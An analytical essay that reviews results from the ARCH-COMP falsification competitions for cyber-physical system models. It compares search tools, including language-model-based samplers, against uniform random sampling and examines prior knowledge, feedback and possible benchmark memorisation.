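Participants agree on the models and specifications, run their own tools and submit the results. They entered eight tools in 2026. Besides the automatic transmission, the five cars and the F-16, the models include an engine fuel controller, a neural network that holds a magnet at a set height, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. The organisers added five synthetic models in 2025.

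In the 2019 competition, each tool had 50 searches per specification, with up to 300 simulations in each (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019, *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*). By 2024, the limits were 10 searches and 1,500 simulations (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*), and they have not changed since. Running fewer searches makes the falsification rate less precise, while allowing more simulations per search gives slow tools more chance to succeed.

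The 2019 edition also introduced the free and prescribed input formats. In the free format, participants choose the signals, but their choice has to be "reasonable" and can't rely on knowing where the violations are. In the prescribed format for the five cars, the first car's throttle and brake each stay constant for 5 seconds at a time over 100 seconds, so 40 numbers describe each test input. The magnet's target height has only three constant segments.

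The scores below come from the prescribed format, because the free-format results mix different kinds of input. The tools CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the prescribed format, and Khandait and colleagues copied the tools' scores into the free-format table. ForeSee's scores for the transmission and the cars are also identical in the two tables.

Since 2021 the organisers have rerun the submitted counterexamples to check that the inputs stay within the allowed ranges, that the run violates the specification, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict. In the first year this uncovered configuration errors and numerical differences between computers, according to Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*. The organisers therefore allowed some tolerance. If a tool had reported that a run broke the speed limit of 120, the run still counted as a violation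 when its robustness in the rerun was positive but below 1.2. This tolerance is generous, since full throttle exceeds the limit by only about 0.2.

The check can also reject good results. The fuel controller's throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees in one mode, and two tools submitted values so close to the limit that the export file rounded them to 61.2. The checker marked those inputs as invalid. The checker does not verify how many simulations a search used, so those counts come from the participants' own records.

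### Two tools that learn from the whole run

ConBO-LS, Part-X and ForeSee reduce each run to one or more robustness scores. Two other tools learn from the signals themselves.

FReaK took part in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. It builds a surrogate, a cheap approximation of the simulator, by a method called Koopman linearisation. The idea is to track extra quantities so that everything changes linearly over time. Suppose that at each step a becomes 0.9a and b becomes 0.5b + a². The second rule isn't linear. If the model also tracks c = a², then c becomes 0.81c and b becomes 0.5b + c, so all three rules are linear. FReaK can't know the right extra quantities, so it uses up to 20 random wave-shaped functions of the measured signals and fits the linear rules to the data. It then works as follows:

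1. Simulate one random test case.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the runs so far.
3. Compute which states the surrogate can reach with the allowed inputs.
4. Use an optimisation solver to find the run with the lowest robustness within that set.
5. Simulate the input of that run on the real model. If the run satisfies the specification, add it to the data and return to step 2.

Most of the search runs on the surrogate, which takes little compute, and only step 5 requires a new simulation. If the surrogate is poor, that simulation is wasted as a test but still provides data for the surrogate.

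CRLFal, introduced in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to build the input piece by piece during the simulation. One neural network, the actor, chooses each piece based on the system's current outputs. After each piece, a monitor estimates how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation, and CRLFal uses that estimate as a reward. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the rewards that will follow a given choice, and the actor learns to make choices with high predicted rewards. CRLFal gets feedback many times per run, while an ordinary sampler gets it once. CRLFal's developers gave it a budget of only 100 simulations.

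### The scores

Each cell in the table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. FReaK's scores come from Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, and the rest come from the 2026 report. The 2026 report carries over the 2025 scores for ConBO-LS and Part-X, both part of Ψ-TaLiRo. Those scores and the ones for uniform random sampling are the same as in 2024.

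| Specification | Uniform random | ConBO-LS | Part-X | ForeSee | CRLFal | FReaK (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (4.5) |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 10 (6.5) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (2.2) |
| AT53: third gear lasts at least 2.5 seconds | 10 (1.5) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (2.2) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (13) | 10 (3.9) |
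| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (308) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 10 (17) |
| CC2: gap between last two cars keeps returning to 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (15) | 10 (18) | 0 | 10 (4.2) | 10 (3.3) |
| CC4: gap keeps returning to 8 and stays there for 5 seconds | 0 | 1 (1,387) | 0 | 8 (523) | 8 (44) | 10 (1,350) |
| CCx: all four gaps stay above 7.5 | 6 (397) | 10 (244) | 10 (607) | 10 (102) | 10 (40) | 7 (1,724) |
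| NNx: magnet follows a set path | 8 (457) | 10 (144) | 10 (191) | 0 | not run | 10 (165) |
| PM: pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 seconds | 6 (576) | 10 (201) | 8 (254) | 0 | not run | not run |
| SC: condenser pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | no score | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

Ernst and colleagues suggested in 2019 that future editions might classify the specifications by difficulty and by how often random sampling violates them. Random sampling has a clear score on 22 specifications in the prescribed format. It violated 15 of them in all ten searches, needing fewer than 100 simulations on average for 10 of those. It violated three in only some of the searches and four in none. The next table uses these groups and counts successful searches.

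| Results of random sampling | Searches per tool | Uniform random | ConBO-LS | Part-X | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded, mean under 100 (10 specifications) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Always succeeded, mean over 100 (5 specifications) | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Failed sometimes or always (7 specifications) | 70 | 20 | 46 | 48 | 46 |

All the gains in success rate come from the last group, which necessarily favours the other tools somewhat because it contains the specifications on which random sampling failed. Part-X's totals include 20 successes on the fuel controller that the organisers' check did not confirm, 10 of them in the last group. Without those 10, Part-X still has 38 successes in that group, nearly twice as many as random sampling.

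In the first group, searches are already short, so the tools can save few simulations. Part of ConBO-LS's performance there also isn't due to feedback, because it draws 100 test cases before its statistical model starts choosing any. Its mean was below 100 simulations on all ten specifications, so most of its successes there came before the model chose any tests. This helps explain why its means are often close to those of random sampling, such as 15 and 12 on CC2.

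For one fuel controller specification, which concerns the ratio of air to fuel after sudden throttle changes, random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations. ConBO-LS found one in each of its ten searches, taking 101.8 simulations on average (median 101). It usually found the violation with the first or second test case that its model chose.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank tools by falsification rate and then by mean number of simulations. By that rule, FReaK did better than random sampling on 17 of the 20 specifications both had tried, CRLFal on 13 of 16, and ConBO-LS and ForeSee each on 14 of 22. Many of those wins are small. The number of simulations needed varies so much that if the same random sampler were run in two sets of ten searches, the two means would differ by a factor of two or more about one time in eight.

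FReaK and CRLFal have the best records, which suggests that learning from whole signals helps. However, CRLFal was tested only on the transmission and the cars, so its count covers a different set of specifications from the other tools' counts.

### The speed limit

Active search has its clearest advantage at the speed limit of 120. The violating fraction there is below about 0.0002, so random sampling would probably need at least 5,000 simulations on average to find a violation. Part-X found one in all ten searches, after about 31 simulations on average. Even at a violating fraction of 0.0002, a random search of 31 simulations would succeed about 0.6% of the time, so luck cannot explain Part-X's results.

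The score is a good guide here, but not every tool that used it did well. Like Part-X, ConBO-LS uses Gaussian processes, but it succeeded in only five searches in the prescribed format and none in the free one.

A passive sampler can also break the limit if it doesn't sample uniformly. In the 2019 and 2021 competitions, Breach began each search by simulating up to 64 corner points and then 36 Halton points, and only then used optimisation. In the free format, where its developers had chosen a signal with few control points, Breach broke the speed limit at the 11th simulation in all 50 searches, without using the results of the first ten. In the prescribed format, which has many more corners, it failed in all 50.

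### Where random sampling wins

Random sampling beat active search most clearly on AT6b, where it found a violation in all ten searches, after 472 simulations on average. ConBO-LS found a violation in six of ten searches, after 782 simulations on average.

The score is a poor guide for this specification. To violate it, the car must exceed a speed of 50 within 8 seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 seconds. The robustness is the larger of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 50 minus the top speed. Here are three made-up runs:

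| Peak engine speed (rpm) | Top speed in first 8 seconds | Peak − 3,000 | 50 − top speed | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 | −10 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 2,900 | 30 | −100 | 20 | 20 |

The first two runs score the same, although the first is already fast enough. The third scores far better because the driver was gentle with the throttle, but a violation needs a fast start. An optimiser that follows the score will first move towards gentle driving and then have to find a way to speed up without exceeding 3,000 rpm. This is the scale problem again, and it probably explains part of ConBO-LS's result. ForeSee, which avoids comparing the two numbers, needed 252 simulations.

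Chance could also have contributed. If four of the twenty searches would have failed under either method, all four would have been ConBO-LS searches about one time in 23. But random sampling also beat ConBO-LS in both input formats on the three related specifications, which have different speed limits or combine them. These eight results aren't independent, because ConBO-LS tests all the transmission's specifications with the same simulations.

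ConBO-LS's means may include failed searches, which the competition's means are supposed to leave out. On CC4, ConBO-LS succeeded once, so its mean and median should be equal, but they are 1,387.3 and 1,500. Those are exactly the mean and median of all ten searches if nine failed after 1,500 simulations and one succeeded after 373. If ConBO-LS's other means also include failures, its six successes on AT6b took only about 304 simulations on average, fewer than random sampling's 472.

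Random sampling still used fewer simulations on average than ConBO-LS on AT6b. With each failed search counted as 1,500 simulations, random sampling averaged 472 per search. ConBO-LS averaged 782 if its published mean already includes failed searches and about 1,069 if it doesn't.

ForeSee did worse than random sampling on some easy specifications. It found no violation of CC2 in ten searches, although random sampling needed only 12 simulations on average. CRLFal needed more simulations than random sampling on AT2, AT53 and one other gear specification. On AT53 it used 13, compared with 1.5 for random sampling. CRLFal has to train two neural networks, which puts it at a disadvantage on AT53 because two thirds of random test cases there are counterexamples.

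### Specifications that hardly any tool breaks

In the 2019, 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports, no tool that tried the steam condenser benchmark in the prescribed format found a violation. Its specification, SC, requires the pressure to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run. The input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and it stays constant within each of 20 segments of 1.75 seconds.

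Some tools did break it in the free format, so the system itself can fail:

- S-TaLiRo succeeded in all 50 searches in 2019 and 2021, after about 62 simulations on average. It combined simulated annealing with a local search that follows gradients, and it could vary the length of each stretch of input.
- Breach succeeded in 48 of 50 searches in 2021, using a regular pulse with an adjustable period and delay as its input.
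- zlscheck, whose developers rewrote the model in another programming language so that the tool could calculate gradients exactly, succeeded in all 50 searches in 2021, after 2.1 simulations on average.
- FReaK succeeded in all ten searches in 2024 and 2025, after 45.1 simulations on average.

Nobody knows whether SC has a violation in the prescribed format. If it doesn't, every failure to find one is a correct result, and SC can't be used to tell which sampler is better. The same question applies to the synthetic specification SB2, since every tool that tried it in 2025 and 2026 failed.

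On CC4, random sampling and Part-X failed in every search, CRLFal succeeded in eight after about 44 simulations, and FReaK succeeded in all ten but took 1,350. CRLFal would be a much better choice for this specification with a budget of 100 simulations, but FReaK has the higher falsification rate at the full budget.

### Part-X's estimates of the violating fraction

The random searches can be used to check Part-X's 95% confidence intervals for the violating fraction. On AT6b, for example, random sampling found 10 counterexamples in 4,722 simulations, an estimated violating fraction of about 0.21%. In the table, each failed random search counts as 1,500 simulations.

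| Specification | Random: counterexamples / simulations | Random estimate | Part-X interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 / 15,000 | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 10 / 479 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| NN (magnet settles near its target) | 10 / 2,772 | 0.36% | 0 to 13.6% |
| PM (pacemaker) | 6 / 9,455 | 0.06% | 0 to 0.34% |
| AT6b | 10 / 4,722 | 0.21% | 3.4% to 19.7% |
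| CC1 (gap of at most 40) | 10 / 164 | 6.1% | 28.3% to 88.6% |
| AT52 (second gear) | 10 / 741 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| Fuel ratio after throttle changes | 0 / 15,000 | below 0.02% | 59.0% to 72.7% |

The first four intervals agree with random sampling, although some are very wide. The other four don't.

For AT6b, random sampling found 10 counterexamples in 4,722 simulations, an average of one per 472. If the violating fraction were at least 3.4%, it would have needed at most about 29 simulations per counterexample on average. Part-X's own searches don't fit its interval either, since they took 308 simulations on average to find a first violation.

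The interval for AT52 is too low. Its upper bound is zero, although Part-X found a violation in all ten searches. For the fuel ratio, Part-X estimates that more than half of the parameter space violates the specification, but the organisers' check confirmed none of its ten counterexamples.

Khandait and colleagues publish the intervals without analysing them, and the cause of the mismatches is unknown. Part-X did well as a search method on most of these specifications, but its lower bound on the share of failing test cases is at least 16 times too high for AT6b, and its upper bound for AT52 implies that no test cases fail.

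### How far the scores are comparable

ConBO-LS uses a single budget of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's specifications, while the rules allow 1,500 for each. For the transmission's ten specifications, it therefore had a tenth of the total that other tools could use. It searches for violations of all the specifications it hasn't yet violated together, so its count for AT6b can include simulations mainly aimed at violating the speed limit. This makes the comparison with random sampling harder on ConBO-LS than on a tool that tests one specification at a time, though an engineer with several specifications to test might still prefer its approach.

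Other entries seem to exceed the limit of 1,500. FReaK's mean for CCx is 1,724, and FlexiFal's means for some of the synthetic models in 2025 are between 4,000 and 7,000. Part-X's developers set its maximum to 2,000.

The counts leave out some simulations. In 2024 a tool called NNFal found a violation of the speed limit in two searches out of ten, after 1.5 simulations on average. That average excludes the simulated runs of the car that its developers had already used to train a neural network. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial data set for each specification by trial and error, keeping it as small as they could while still finding violations. The counts also leave out the work of writing ATheNA's scores by hand. Random sampling needs no such preparation, so its counts include everything.

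Results for the same tool also change from year to year. ForeSee broke the speed limit in ten searches in 2024, five in 2025 and eight in 2026, which could be chance. It broke CC2 in eight searches in 2024, two in 2025 and none in 2026, a drop that chance is unlikely to explain. ARIsTEO, which searches a simple surrogate model, broke one fuel-control specification on the first simulation in all 50 searches in 2021, but failed in all ten searches each year from 2024 to 2026. ForeSee still breaks that specification on the first simulation every time, although random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations. A tool has no earlier results to guide its first simulation, so either ForeSee's starting point happens to be a counterexample or the set-ups differ.

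Many entries are missing, and readers can mistake a missing entry for a failure. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list uniform random sampling as failing in all ten searches on the steam condenser, the F-16 and two magnet specifications in the free format. Khandait and colleagues state in their 2025 report that nobody ran random sampling on those four. It might well have failed on some of them, but it succeeded in eight of ten searches on one of the magnet specifications in the prescribed format.

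The organisers did not try to combine the scores into one ranking in the 2019, 2024, 2025 or 2026 reports. Khandait and colleagues write that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others, so they name no winner for 2026. They advise engineers to choose the tool that suits their needs, and note that some tools have to be tuned for each experiment, which can take a lot of time.

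## How much of the gain comes from feedback, and how much from prior knowledge?

An active sampler can beat uniform random sampling by learning from its simulations or by starting from better assumptions about where violations lie. Comparing it with uniform sampling can't separate these two effects, because uniform sampling has neither advantage. A passive sampler with the same assumptions is a better baseline. Violations found on the first simulation are also useful evidence, because the sampler has no feedback yet.

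### Extreme values and signal shapes

Line search, a method from Chalmers University of Technology, combines learning with prior knowledge. It draws a random line through the parameter space, optimises the score along that line for a few rounds, and then draws another. In one version the lines run past the edges of the space, which makes extreme values more likely. For example, suppose throttle and brake both range from 0 to 100, and a line starts at (60, 40) and gains 2 in throttle for every 1 it loses in brake. After fifty steps it reaches (160, −10), which the tool clips to (100, 0). Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes that the method prioritises extreme values because they are known to violate specifications often. A passive sampler can also prioritise extreme values.

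In the Chalmers comparison of Bayesian optimisation methods, line search found violations of the hard specifications in 65% of searches, against 9% for the passive sampler that alternates between corners and random points. Both methods favour extremes, so feedback probably explains much of the gap, although the way the researchers sorted the specifications exaggerates the gap.

The shape of the input signal is another assumption. *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) compared several shapes on 44 specifications, with five searches per specification and up to 1,000 simulations per search. A pulse alternates between a low and a high value, while a step signal holds each value and then jumps to the next. The other shapes were sine waves, constant values, and control points joined by straight lines or smooth curves. Each shape had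 one, three or five adjustable numbers per input signal. The table shows how many of the 220 searches succeeded.

| Signal shape, numbers per signal | Corners and random points (passive) | Line search | TuRBO | πBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 | 140 | 150 | 142 | 147 |
| Pulse, 1 | 165 | 165 | 165 | 165 |
| Straight lines, 3 | 160 | 180 | 180 | 178 |
| Sine wave, 3 | 185 | 193 | 175 | 194 |
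| Pulse, 3 | 185 | 207 | 214 | 204 |
| Steps, 3 | 200 | 213 | 205 | 211 |
| Straight lines, 5 | 180 | 205 | 203 | 195 |
| Pulse, 5 | 195 | 202 | 209 | 202 |

With three numbers per signal, changing from straight lines to steps gave the passive sampler 40 more successes. Replacing the passive sampler with the best active one gave 20 more successes with straight lines, 13 with steps and 29 with pulses. The choice of shape therefore mattered at least as much as feedback. With a one-number pulse, which can only jump between the lowest and highest values, feedback added no successes, but it shortened the average search from 17 simulations with the passive sampler to 6 with TuRBO.

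The passive sampler's results are less certain than they look. In all 13 set-ups the study reports, its total number of successful searches is exactly five times the number of specifications it broke, so for each specification either all five searches succeeded or none did. The five searches probably used the same random points, in which case they count as a single search.

Sine waves covered the possible values and frequencies best but were not the best at finding violations. Ramezani and colleagues suggest this is because sine waves are too regular, while typical counterexamples contain sudden jumps. They also cite a study by Eddeland, Donzé and Åkesson in which adaptive methods beat simple ones based on corners and random points only in relatively rare, difficult cases.

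Feedback and prior knowledge worked together on the steam condenser. TuRBO broke its specification in all five searches with a three-number pulse, after 126 simulations on average. Line search and the passive sampler failed with the same pulse, and no sampler succeeded with any other shape. The Chalmers group introduced pulses because other researchers had already found a counterexample to this specification that switched regularly between the two extreme values. The group also chose which of the pulse's numbers to vary by testing combinations with TuRBO on benchmark problems. Some of the pulse's success on these benchmarks therefore comes from prior knowledge of them.

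Describing the input with more numbers can also make violations harder to find. In the competition, uniform random sampling found no violation of CC4, a specification for the five cars. With a one-number pulse, the passive sampler found one in all five searches, after 393 simulations on average. With three or five numbers it always failed, while TuRBO still succeeded in five and three searches, respectively.

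### A second score written by hand

ATheNA lets an engineer put knowledge into the score, through the hand-written part that it averages with ordinary robustness. Its developers wrote that part after studying the inside of each model. Khandait and colleagues list what the hand-written scores reward and how much weight robustness keeps:

| Specification | What the hand-written score rewards | Weight of robustness |
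|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | High throttle for 17 seconds, little braking for 25 | 0.4 |
| AT51 (first gear) | First three throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50%, with hard braking | 0 |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | Throttle values that form an upward arc, brake values a downward one | 0 |
| AT6b (speed and engine limits) | Average throttle near 45%, little braking | 0.4 |
| PM (pacemaker) | A low setting for the minimum heart rate | 0.5 |

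For AT51 and AT54 the weight is zero, so robustness does not guide the search. Simulated annealing then looks for an input that matches the engineer's description and uses the simulator only to check whether that input is a counterexample.

In the prescribed input format, ATheNA did better than uniform random sampling on 9 of the 22 specifications with clear random scores and worse on 11, ranking by falsification rate and then by mean number of simulations. It helped most on the specification for the air-to-fuel ratio after sudden throttle changes, which it falsified in nine of ten searches, while random sampling never did. In the free format, it falsified AT51 in five of ten searches, compared with one for random sampling, but it never falsified AT54, which random sampling falsified three times.

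ATheNA also never found a violation of the speed limit, although its score rewards the right behaviour. The prior knowledge is built into the score, so the search still has to reach full throttle from wherever it starts, and the violating region is so narrow that getting close is not enough. A sampler that tries full throttle first avoids this search.

### A language model as the sampler

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the optimiser with a large language model. It works as follows:

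1. A program reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the model's files, and the names of the relevant outputs from the specification.
2. The tool puts these into a prompt that asks for one test case that is likely to violate the specification.
3. The language model replies with a list of numbers, such as ten values for the throttle and brake.
4. The simulator runs the test case, and a monitor computes the robustness and the critical time, the moment that determined the score.
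5. If the robustness is negative, the search stops. Otherwise the tool adds the result to the prompt and returns to step 3.

The prompt keeps the ten most recent test cases in the order the tool tried them, without sorting them by score. The tool doesn't start with random test cases, so the language model chooses even the first one.

The main experiment used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 specifications in the free format, with ten searches per specification. To save money, each search ran at most 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 in the competition. LLM-Falsifier ranked first against the 2025 competition tools on 14 of the 21 specifications, including two ties with FReaK.

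On six specifications, the sampler found a violation with the first simulation in all ten searches. One of the six was the speed limit, which uniform random sampling never violated. The sampler received no feedback in these searches, so it was in effect passive, and all its advantage came from prior knowledge or from habits in choosing numbers that happened to work.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call such a result nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, because it has no information before its first simulation. But in the competition scores they reproduce, FReaK breaks the F-16 specification on the first simulation in every search, so a numerical tool can also start from a good point.

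Feedback must have played some part on the specifications that took several simulations. On AT6b, which neither full throttle nor gentle driving violates, LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 simulations on average, compared with 251.3 for uniform random sampling.

The tool failed in every search on AT51, AT54, the steam condenser and NNβ, a version of the magnet specification NN that tolerates a larger error and is therefore harder to violate. FReaK found violations of all four in every search. The small budget explains the tool's failures at most in part, because FReaK needed fewer than 50 simulations on average for each specification.

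On NN itself, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of its ten searches, after 97 simulations, while uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. The different budgets don't explain the gap, because at that rate a random search limited to 100 simulations would still succeed about 93% of the time.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues think the method does best when signal names have clear physical meanings, as "throttle" and "speed" do, and worse when the connection is indirect. They also attribute the method's failures on the gear specifications to flat robustness scores, which stay at fixed levels such as 0.5, so the prompt history shows no progress.

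The language model also takes time. On the transmission, each round took 81.8 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini, so 4.7 rounds take more than six minutes. At the speed of Abbas and colleagues' transmission simulations in 2011, 251 random simulations would take about 23 seconds. When one simulation takes two hours, the language model's time hardly matters.

### What each part of the prompt adds

The researchers also tested four versions of the prompt, each adding something to the one before:

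- The first gives only numbered inputs with their ranges, and the robustness of earlier test cases.
- The second adds the specification and the names of the inputs and outputs.
- The third adds the values of the output signals at several times in each earlier run.
- The fourth adds the critical time and the signal values at that moment.

The second version mainly adds prior knowledge, since names let the language model connect the numbers with what it has learned about cars. The later versions make the feedback richer. The tests used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, and again up to 100 simulations. The table gives successful searches out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets.

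| Specification | Numbers only | Plus names and formula | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a (speed and engine limits) | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
| AT6b (speed and engine limits) | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| CC1 (gap of at most 40) | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) |
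| CC5 (gaps between two pairs of cars) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx (magnet follows a set path) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| All 21 specifications, out of 210 | 128 | 137 | 138 | 138 |

For AT1 and CC1, almost all the improvement came with the names. For AT6a and AT6b, it came mainly with the output values and critical times. An obviously extreme input violates AT1 and CC1, while AT6a and AT6b require a compromise that the search has to adjust.

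Across all the specifications, names and formulas added nine successes, while the two kinds of richer feedback added one. Richer feedback mostly shortened searches that would have succeeded anyway. On CC5, adding names worsened the results, perhaps because they suggested the wrong kind of driving.

The NNx row shows that a hit on the first simulation doesn't prove that the language model reasoned about the system. The first prompt gave the model no names and no specification, yet its first test case was a counterexample in all ten searches. The model probably has a default choice, such as the middle of every range, that happens to violate this specification.

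The bare prompt also did well on the speed limit, with nine successes out of ten after about 25 simulations. Learning from the scores could explain this, but so could a tendency to try round numbers and limits such as 0 and 100. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues didn't test a fifth version with names but no history of earlier results, which would have separated these explanations more cleanly.

The researchers looked at the reasoning that an open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote out. For the speed limit, the model wrote "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed" before any simulation. The reasoning traces for gpt-5-mini are not public, so the researchers treat such examples as illustrations and not as direct evidence of how the main results came about.

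### GLLMPro in the 2026 competition

GLLMPro, a tool from Åbo Akademi University, entered the 2026 competition with the same basic idea. It prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 with the specification, the original signal names and the robustness of earlier tests, and GPT-5 returns a batch of up to eight test cases. Before simulating them, the tool discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tested, and these don't count towards the budget of 1,500.

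It has results for 19 specifications in the prescribed format, and succeeded in 184 of 190 searches. Here are some of them, with the mean number of simulations in brackets:

| Specification | Uniform random | ATheNA | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 | 0 | 10 (1) |
| AFC27 (fuel ratio after throttle changes) | 0 | 9 (242) | 10 (1.3) |
| PM (pacemaker) | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | 10 (4.8) |
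| CC2 (gap keeps returning to 15) | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (1.1) |
| NN (magnet settles near its target) | 10 (277) | 10 (53) | 10 (158) |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 10 (48) | 10 (119) | 10 (161) |
| AT6c (speed and engine limits) | 10 (327) | 10 (229) | 8 (239) |
| CC5 (gaps between two pairs of cars) | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 7 (251) |

GLLMPro did better than uniform random sampling on 11 of the 18 specifications tested with both, and worse on 7. Its advantage was often very large. For example, it usually needed one simulation to violate the fuel-ratio specification, which random sampling never violated.

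On nine specifications, GLLMPro needed fewer than eight simulations on average. If its first batch was full, most of those successes came from test cases the language model proposed before seeing any results. When the first guesses failed, GLLMPro performed much more like an ordinary sampler, and sometimes performed poorly.

GLLMPro's result on NN may also help explain why LLM-Falsifier failed on it. GLLMPro succeeded every time, but its median was 113 simulations, so a limit of 100 would have stopped at least half of its searches. However, the two used different input formats, and NN was much easier for random sampling in LLM-Falsifier's format.

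Khandait and colleagues report no results for GLLMPro in several cases, including the difficult specifications CC4 and CCx. GLLMPro records which earlier tests each proposal builds on, so one could count how many counterexamples came from refining earlier tests and how many from fresh guesses, but the competition report does not give these counts.

### Could the language model remember the benchmarks?

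Prior knowledge may be general, such as knowing that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster, or specific to these tests. The transmission model is based on an example by MathWorks, the company behind Matlab, and researchers have used it as a benchmark for about a decade. Competition reports with the specifications have been online since 2017. Participants also submit the exact input signals of their counterexamples, and the organisers share models and validation results in a public archive. All of this could have been in a language model's training data.

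Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss whether the language model recognised the benchmark. Names improved the results, which could be because the model used them to reason about cars or because they helped it recognise a familiar benchmark. The failures on AT51 and AT54 are some evidence against recall, because other tools had found violations of both. The speed limit doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, since anyone who has driven a car would try full throttle.

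Researchers who study language models and code have faced the same problem. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested models on code with its names replaced. It also altered the inputs, and the models occasionally returned answers to the original problems. *ALIAS* (2026), a study of memorisation when language models write specifications in the formal language TLA+, mentions another project that renamed modules to limit contamination (test material leaking into training data).

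Renaming "throttle" to "input 1" would keep the language model from using its general knowledge of cars as well as any memory of the benchmark, so it would not separate the two. A more informative test would keep the names and change the system. For example, an engineer could alter the speeds at which the transmission shifts, so that the published counterexamples no longer work but others exist. Uniform random sampling could confirm that the new version is about as hard as the old one. If the language model needed many more simulations on the new version, or kept proposing the old counterexamples, it would probably be relying on memory. A company's unpublished model would be a good second test.

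Swapping the throttle and brake labels would measure the gain from feedback instead. The sampler's first guess would then apply full braking, and the car would not move. A sampler that learns well from feedback should reverse its choice within a few simulations, while one that relies on names would keep braking.

### Putting the knowledge into a passive sampler

A language model makes its first guess without feedback, and a passive sampler can make the same guess if someone builds it into the sampling distribution. The fair comparison for the speed limit is therefore with a passive sampler that favours extremes. In the free format, Breach violated the speed limit on its 11th simulation by working through a list of corner points. Against that baseline, knowing what the pedals do saved LLM-Falsifier ten simulations, rather than the thousands it appears to save compared with uniform sampling.

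An engineer can also express this knowledge as probabilities. Suppose a sampler sets each throttle value to its maximum with probability 0.9 and each brake value to zero with probability 0.9. If violating the speed limit requires six inputs at those extremes, each draw succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the search takes about two simulations on average.

The same distribution would rarely find a failure that needs the opposite inputs, because it draws them with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The engineer can limit this risk by drawing half the test cases from the informed distribution and half uniformly. Finding a speed limit violation then takes about four simulations on average. Any other violation that a uniform sample triggers with probability p takes at most 2/p simulations on average, so a wrong guess at most doubles the number that uniform sampling alone would need.

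A language model could write such a distribution once, before the search begins, instead of choosing every test case. The simulations could then run in parallel, without a delay of a minute or more between them. But for specifications like AT6b, this would give up the adjustments that took LLM-Falsifier from a reasonable first guess to a violation within about five simulations.
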